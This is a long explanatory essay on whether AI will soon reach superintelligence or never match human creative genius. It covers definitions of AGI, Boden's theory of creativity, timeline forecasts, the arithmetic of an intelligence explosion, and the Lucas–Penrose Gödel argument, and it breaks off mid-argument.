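# Will AI Soon Surpass Us, or Never Match Human Creative Genius?

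## What exactly do the two sides claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people treat as the birth of the field, named creativity, invention and discovery as goals, as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity*. Seventy years later, some people expect AI to outperform the best humans at nearly everything within a few years, while others doubt that a machine will ever produce original work as good as Einstein's or Beethoven's. In one version, these views contradict each other. But both camps use their main terms in several senses, so many of the people who seem to disagree could all be right.

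### Superintelligence, AGI and genius

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The wording now in common use comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

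In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The date matters because experts with later technology might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term. Roughly, it means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do, but definitions differ on which humans. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores machines from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI economically, as "highly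 autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the newsletter Big Technology that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the scientists and artists we most admire. He wants it to produce a new theory of physics on the order of general relativity, not just solve a hard equation. His standard therefore includes genius, and is far higher than the one used by Genewein and colleagues, who are researchers at his own company.

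*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of these definitions because, it argues, human cognition is not general. It proposes looking instead at how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The disagreement over definitions has also had commercial consequences. The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out the problem with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which depended on knowing when AGI had arrived.

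Creative genius is the capacity to make work that is new to history (which rules out even a brilliant rediscovery), among the best in its field, and able to change what others in that field do. The last condition makes genius slow to recognise, so if a machine had made a great work last year, we might not know it yet. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whom colleagues reviled for telling doctors that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever, and van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime.

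### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden counts an idea as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, where "new" can mean new to the person who has it or new to history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. In science, the BACON family of programs rediscovered Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from the data that scientists had used centuries before. As an example of an idea new to history, Boden cites a program from the early 1980s that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip. The design won a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

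Only historical novelty can make someone a genius, though personal novelty tells us more about how a mind or a program reaches an idea. Novelty is unusually hard to establish with today's AI. When a system's training text covers nearly the whole Web, the system may have absorbed an apparent invention from an obscure page.

New ideas arise in three ways, according to Boden.

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Physicists did this when they pictured the atom as a small solar system, and Shakespeare did it when he compared sleep to knitting in *Macbeth*. The ideas need a meaningful link. In Shakespeare's comparison, sleep mends a worried mind much as a knitter mends a torn sleeve. Without such a link, the result is no better than a random pairing.

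*Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking. In *AI artificial imagination*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Boden gives the examples of another molecule within a known area of chemistry and another impressionist painting. She compares this kind of creativity to turning off the motorway with a road map in the car and being surprised by a village that was already on the map.

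In *transformational* creativity, someone alters or drops a rule that defined the style, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Chemists had treated organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring and opened up aromatic chemistry. A portrait with a single viewpoint shows only one eye of a face in profile. The cubists gave up the single viewpoint, and Picasso's *The Weeping Woman* (1937) shows both eyes on the same side of the woman's face.

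Boden finds genius in combination and exploration as well as transformation, whereas many sceptics equate it with transformation alone. Shakespeare's images are combinations, and even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring conceptual spaces they had opened in rare moments. The boundary between exploration and transformation is also blurred, since any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was not possible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or deep.

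Boden thought combination was harder for a computer than transformation, because it draws on an enormous stock of ordinary and cultural knowledge that no program then had. Language models have since gone a long way towards filling that gap. The difficulty with transformation was judging the results. Programs that mutated their own rules at random had been producing startling images since the early 1990s, but they could not tell which were worth keeping, so a human usually chose. That difficulty remains, and the missing ability is usually called taste, the ability to judge which questions, ideas or works are worth pursuing before any test can settle the matter.

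### How the machines work

Most of the current argument is about large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers train it to predict text. The units of text are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over a vast body of writing. As Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) set out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

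p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

To produce text, the system draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the passage, and predicts again.

A model at this stage is good at continuing text the way people would have. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The scores may come from people who say which answer they prefer, or from a checkable task, meaning one with an easy and reliable way to score the result, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Nobody has such a way to score poems. On a checkable task, training rewards whatever works, including methods no human has ever used, rather than what a human would probably have written next.

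In mathematics the checker is often Lean, a programming language for proofs. The user writes the theorem in Lean's formal notation, followed by a proof in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Once they have, they can rely on the proof regardless of who or what wrote it, or how confidently it was presented.

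An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. At each turn, the model receives the user's request, the latest result from its surroundings and a summary of earlier turns. It produces reasoning and then an action, usually code. An ordinary program runs the code and adds the outcome to the next turn, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. An agent can therefore search, run an experiment, discard a failed attempt and try again. Franceschelli and Musolesi emphasise that the model is still the same text predictor, called repeatedly.

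### Four doubts

A person who says that AI cannot match human genius may have any of four claims in mind.

The boldest claim is that no machine will ever match human creative genius. Because this covers machines nobody has designed yet, it needs an argument from principle. The best-known one goes back to Ada Lovelace, who argued in the nineteenth century that a computer originates nothing and only does what we order it to do. Boden treats the claim that computers could not even appear creative as a factual claim, and considers it false. She adds that this does not mean anyone will engineer a new Shakespeare in practice.

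A narrower claim is that present methods cannot match human creative genius. Franceschelli and Musolesi defend a version of this, arguing that language-model agents can work between the examples in their training data and go some way beyond them, but cannot step outside the dimensions that define a field. The agents therefore combine and explore ideas without transforming the field. Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that the agents cannot perform abduction, which is inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact (as opposed to deducing consequences or generalising from data). The reason they give is that an agent chooses each action by predicting a likely continuation of human text. They add that letting the agent invent its own tools does not help, because the same predictor writes the tools.

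That argument has a gap, which Franceschelli and Musolesi partly acknowledge. They make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern, and long training against a checker might do that. Their case is therefore strong against a pure text predictor but much weaker against the systems that now do mathematics. Genewein and colleagues treat a related worry as an open question. They call it the abstraction barrier: AI that learns mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. A shift towards learning by interaction might remove the barrier. Large groups of agents might also get well past human level even if the barrier still limited each agent.

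Another claim is that machines have not done it yet. Someone can believe this and still expect superintelligence soon, because the claim describes only the record so far. It can also go out of date in months. In April 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi's example of AI discovery in science was a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 had found by spotting a pattern. The current version of *From AGI to ASI* lists a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a Lean proof of a long-open conjecture about quantum computers.

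The strongest of these three claims implies the other two. If no machine can ever match human creative genius, then present methods cannot, and if present methods cannot, then today's systems have not. The reverse inferences don't hold, so dull machine-written novels are evidence for the weakest claim but very little evidence for the strongest.

The remaining doubt is that nothing a machine made, however good, would count as art or discovery. Boden describes people who would deny that a computer was creative even if its theories were as ground-breaking as Einstein's or its music as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth. They may say that the credit belongs to the programmer, that a thing without consciousness cannot judge its own work, or that art is communication between human beings. The composer David Cope met this attitude with his program Emmy, which wrote music in the style of Bach, Chopin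 and others. It persuaded some very sceptical musicians, but many people would not take the pieces seriously, and some refused to hear them. In 2005 Cope destroyed the program's database, partly for that reason.

Better performance cannot answer this objection, because the people who make it already concede that a machine could perform well. Boden calls the question philosophical and, for now, unanswerable. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly distinguish doing something creative, which may require only intelligence, from being creative, which on stricter definitions also requires sentience. An essay in Aeon attributes much of the confusion about human-like machines to people conflating intelligence, consciousness and personhood, which is easy to do here. A machine's lack of consciousness is no reason to expect it to compose a worse symphony unless someone shows that composing a good one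 requires consciousness.

### Three expectations

The optimists are not all predicting the same thing either. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that does most work, and AI could meet that definition without writing great symphonies, which are a tiny part of the economy. This expectation does not depend on AI becoming much more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, so almost anyone could afford what only the most expensive systems can do now.

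Another expectation is that AI will automate its own research. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher one of its main aims and estimates that AI will do a significant portion of the company's research by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If better AI speeds up AI research, progress could keep accelerating, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues say this process could also stall because experiments take time, making chips requires factories, and nobody yet knows how to measure general ability beyond the human level.

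The most ambitious expectation is superintelligence, AI that beats the best humans at everything or nearly everything. The table compares each expectation with each doubt about genius.

| | AI soon does most work | AI soon automates its own research | Superintelligence soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No machine will ever show genius** | Compatible | Compatible, if AI research can advance without genius | Conflict |
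| **Present methods cannot produce genius** | Compatible | Compatible, and the research may find new methods | Conflict, unless new methods arrive in time |
| **No machine has shown genius yet** | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| **A machine's product would not count** | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

"Genius never" directly contradicts only "superintelligence soon". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence explicitly includes scientific creativity, so anyone who thinks machines will never have scientific genius must also think that superintelligence will never come. The definition leaves more room for doubt about the arts, since a machine could outperform humans in "practically every field" and still be hopeless at lyric poetry. But a sceptic who claimed only that would have conceded nearly everything. "Genius never" also conflicts with "AGI soon" if AGI is used in Hassabis's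 sense. Under other definitions of AGI, both claims could be true, because AI could take over most office work and most laboratory analysis without ever matching Beethoven.

Only the entry for automated research and "genius never" could go either way, because it depends on whether AI research needs genius. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three a year, and that most of the gain came from many small improvements. Making such improvements is exploratory work in Boden's sense, and a machine without genius could presumably do it. But the field has also relied on occasional breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If getting past the abstraction barrier takes another such breakthrough, a sceptic has grounds to expect automated research to stall before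 reaching superintelligence.

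## Why do some people expect superintelligence within years?

The earliest predicted dates for superintelligence come from the people who run AI companies. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi that the world may be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to the Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He said that at some point in its development such a system would do a better job than the heads of many companies and better research than the best scientists. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) reports that he also said he could be wrong. By July he was claiming that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). "Singularity" usually means the point at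 which machines improve too fast for anyone to foresee what follows.

Other company heads give slightly different forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has estimated that AI will surpass people at almost everything by 2027, and Demis Hassabis said at the New Delhi summit that AGI could arrive within five years. A Finnish report, Salkunrakentaja's *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026), includes both forecasts. Hassabis's is bolder than it sounds, because his definition of AGI includes the abilities of the greatest scientists and artists. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given still earlier dates. He predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed.

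All four men sell AI, and critics say this explains their dates. Pontus Wärnestål, a researcher at Halmstad University, says in Realtid's *AI-forskaren* that a company raises its valuation by claiming enormous future value for its product. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, also criticizes people who warn about AI, because their talk of imminent AGI gives the companies free publicity. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), wrote that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ignore any forecast that rests only on the speaker's authority. But it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and some people without a product to sell have reached similar dates.

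The best known of them work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. It also forecasts two earlier milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The other is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

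Kokotajlo's forecasts are very sensitive to the latest models, having moved out by more than two years and back again within sixteen months. His median, the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, was 2028 when the scenario came out. It moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). After new models arrived, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update quote his median for expert-level AI as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without any slowdown imposed by governments.

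### What surveys find

Researchers outside the leading companies mostly give later dates, though these have moved closer too. The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the 2024 survey, the answer was 2098 when the question was instead about automating every occupation. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Only 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The results could also be biased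 toward earlier dates, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a more recent and more careful source. It reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, the latter being people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the organisers asked about a commercially available AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by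 2039. Together, these figures imply very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. Even this standard falls short of genius, since an AI could write better than 90% of professional novelists without ever writing a great novel.

The median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was February 2033 in early September, according to one of those readers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports even earlier estimates from an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. In that poll, 22% thought that AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. For superintelligence, 6% said that it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% expected it to take more than 25 years. The sample was small, and the poll defined AGI as requiring only the level of a well-trained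 person.

Few surveys cover superintelligence itself. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI. The company heads and the AI Futures Project expect a far shorter gap, based on two arguments.

### Extending the trend lines

The simpler argument is to take something that has grown steadily, estimate how much of it a very capable AI would need, and work out when the trend will reach that amount. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the classic example. Cotra estimated how quickly developers were gaining computing power, counting better algorithms as extra power, and made several guesses at how much AGI would need, some based on the human brain. These estimates pointed to AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What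 Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers that about twenty years too late, although Cotra was right that more computing power would drive progress.

Forecasters can now extrapolate from what AI systems do as well as from the computing power they use. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. At 14 points a year, the best model would reach 188 in November 2027 and 202 a year later. But the index compares models with one another, and nobody knows what score would amount to superintelligence, so a rising score doesn't show how close the models are to it.

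Task length is easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR put this length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about double the record less than three weeks earlier. The lengths had been doubling roughly every seven months, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If that pace continued from the May figure, models would reach this success rate on tasks that take experts a 40-hour working week in summer 2028, and on tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year in autumn 2031. If each doubling took half as long, they would reach year-long tasks in early 2029.

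An AI with a year-long task horizon in software might still be unable to replace programmers, so the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is now 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

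Estimates of the first of those numbers vary widely. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 in April 2026. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. The forecast therefore changes surprisingly little given how much people disagree about AI's current usefulness. It depends much more on the growth rate. If the excess doubled every ten months instead of every five, an uplift of 2 today would not reach 20 until early 2030. Much of the evidence for fast growth comes from asking employees, who may overestimate it.

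The group also extrapolates from task length and from the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but I'd be more impressed if different people had supplied the inputs.

 The same few forecasters guessed the parameters for every method, and they concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

An AI that does well on a test may also be unable to do the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Radiologists are still at work. In Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton explains that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had modelled the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked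 to anyone. Software benchmarks may likewise give too narrow a picture of an engineer's job if they leave out the parts that are hard to score.

A deeper objection is that the trend will stop because the present kind of system has limits. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text does not give a machine a working model of the physical world. According to the Hindustan Times, he and Hassabis both questioned at the New Delhi summit whether current designs can reach AGI. (Hassabis's forecast of AGI within five years is consistent with this if he also expects new designs.) In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while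 19% said that present methods are enough and 26% that they might be. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't measure a change in opinion, but they do show that many researchers aren't convinced by extrapolating the trend.

### The intelligence explosion

If AI could find the missing breakthrough itself, the ceiling would matter less. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the basic idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

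Recent versions of the argument start from a more modest AI, one that can do AI research about as well as a human expert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a company runs one hundred thousand such researchers on its chips. This workforce grows as better algorithms let the same chips do more work and as the company buys more chips. Seven doublings would take it past the roughly ten million human researchers now working, and seventeen would take it past the eight billion people alive.

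How fast the doublings come depends on whether AI research gets harder more quickly than the researchers multiply. Let software efficiency mean the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing power can do, and let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply all the research done so far by 2^(1/r). For r = 1.4 that factor is about 1.64, so each doubling needs 1.64 times as much new research as the one before. But efficiency has just doubled, and if AI does all the research, the workforce has doubled with it and works through the research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this fraction of the time the previous one took:

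2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

For r = 1.4 the result is about 0.82, so progress accelerates. For r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. The break-even value is r = 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second doubling** | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.9 months |
| **Fifth doubling** | 20 months | 6 months | 2.7 months |
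| **Tenth doubling** | 87 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| **All ten, a thousandfold gain** | 27 years | 5 years | 2.4 years |

With r = 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 33 months. That can't happen, so r must fall as software approaches its limits. The size of the explosion depends on how far away those limits are.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, which is 1.6 doublings of efficiency. That makes r 1.6 if cumulative research effort doubles every year, but 0.8 if it doubles every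 six months. Which is right depends on what counts as effort, because the number of researchers, their pay and the chips they use for experiments may grow at different rates.

The chips also matter because all the AI researchers have to share them for their experiments. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If doubling the workforce instead raised its output by only 41%, a factor of 2^0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. For r = 1.4 that is 1.16 times as long, so progress would slow down. It would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

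Modellers have begun to include such limits. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model to reflect that a company must train a new system before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast explosions less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allows for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. Another, Eli Lifland, expects faster progress than the model predicts, because AI may also automate the design and manufacture of chips. Better choices of experiment would also speed up progress. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

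METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much automated AI research would change the world, and METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement among them. Anthropic has warned that AI capable of improving itself might be closer than many believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

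The arithmetic also doesn't establish that superintelligence will follow. The formula measures how much AI work the chips can do, not how good the best idea will be. A thousand times as many competent researchers might or might not include an Einstein. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judges it fairly likely that such rapid progress would produce models better than the smartest human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain. That is a reasonable guess, but a sceptic about machine genius can accept every number in the table and still reject it.

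### How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of superintelligence can't be checked yet, but many shorter-range forecasts can. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, developments that the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

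Todd had also been too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were further off. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

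Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), fairly close on two other benchmarks, and far too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as missed, including one each by Altman, Amodei and Musk. The ledger collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be among the least careful. It also gives no credit to predictions that come true a year late, though these do fairly well on Todd's scorecard.

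*AI 2027* is a useful case because it gave dates for so many of its predictions. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also admits some clear misses. For example, the scenario predicted that the Chinese government would push to merge the country's AI projects, but there was no sign of this by August. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

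So the claim that AI forecasts are generally hype doesn't fit the recent record. Todd's review is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the forecasts he scores mostly concern benchmarks, revenue and use at work. Most forecasters, Todd included, also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but that their separate prediction of a transformed world has yet to come true.

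The experts' median of 2050 may well move earlier, because their shorter-term forecasts have often underestimated the pace of progress. How much earlier depends on whether the remaining obstacles resemble those already overcome. FrontierMath problems have known answers, so developers could measure each improvement, but nobody has a comparable test for a new theory of physics or a great symphony.

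## Is there a reason in principle why a machine could not be original?

If machines cannot originate anything, then superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will never arrive, however steeply the trend lines rise. Ada Lovelace made the earliest well-known case for such a limit in 1843, writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, though it could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths.

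Lovelace meant that people needed to know only the series of operations, not the answers, in advance. The engine could then work out results that would take a human too long. She even considered giving it arbitrarily invented formulas, which might produce results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She expected this to be little more than a philosophical amusement, which is a fair judgment of a machine that produces new results but cannot tell which of them matter.

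### Turing's reply

Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machine she knew but had not shown that no machine could think for itself. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital computer. So if any digital computer can be original, Lovelace's engine could have been too, given the right program. In a footnote, he added that her sentence does not contain the word "only", which people tend to insert when they repeat it.

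Turing answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow out of what they were taught, or come from applying familiar principles. The same question applies to today's argument for dismissing a language model's ideas because they come from training on human writing. Einstein had read a lot of physics too, so anyone who makes this argument has to say what he added to his reading that a model could not add.

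Turing also wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect. He thought people underrate such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Nobody does, so working them out is valuable. This is a good defence of a machine that proves theorems, but surprise alone is a poor test of originality. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn to predict its replies, but nobody would call the program creative.

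Turing's remarks on learning are a better answer to Lovelace. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside it. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion", and recommended including a random element. Developers now train language models in roughly this way. They choose the criterion, but they do not know in advance what method the model will learn, so it is misleading to say they ordered the model to use it.

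Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument. He compared minds to a nuclear pile, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small and keeps growing if it is large enough. Most human minds, he thought, are like the small pile, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and left the question open.

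The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a different objection in 1949. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine why it had compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. If it kept giving sensible answers, he thought, Jefferson would stop calling its performance an easy contrivance. Turing's reply addresses the suspicion that the machine is parroting, but not the claim that only a being with feelings could write a good enough sonnet in the first place. Jefferson gave no argument for that claim.

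### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, offered something closer to a proof. It uses a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to this:

G: "This sentence cannot be proved in the system."

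If the system could prove G, G would be false, and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, because it has a definite number of types of operation and starts from a definite number of assumptions. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic then has a Gödel sentence, a truth that we can see but the machine cannot produce. Adding this sentence as an axiom does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds each new Gödel sentence automatically has another that it cannot produce. Lucas concluded that no machine can do everything a mind can do.

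The standard objection is that we do not know G is true unless we know the system is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and ordinary systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional statement too. To beat the machine, a person has to assert G outright. But if human reasoning is a consistent formal system, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything.

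However, people who dislike contradictions can still contradict themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. It stood for eleven years before anyone found the error. Paul Benacerraf objected that the formal system behind a human mind might be too complicated for any human to construct its Gödel sentence. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which puts Lucas in the position he claimed only machines could be in.

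The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. In the 1994 version, he begins by supposing that a formal system F captures all of his own reasoning.

1. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
2. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
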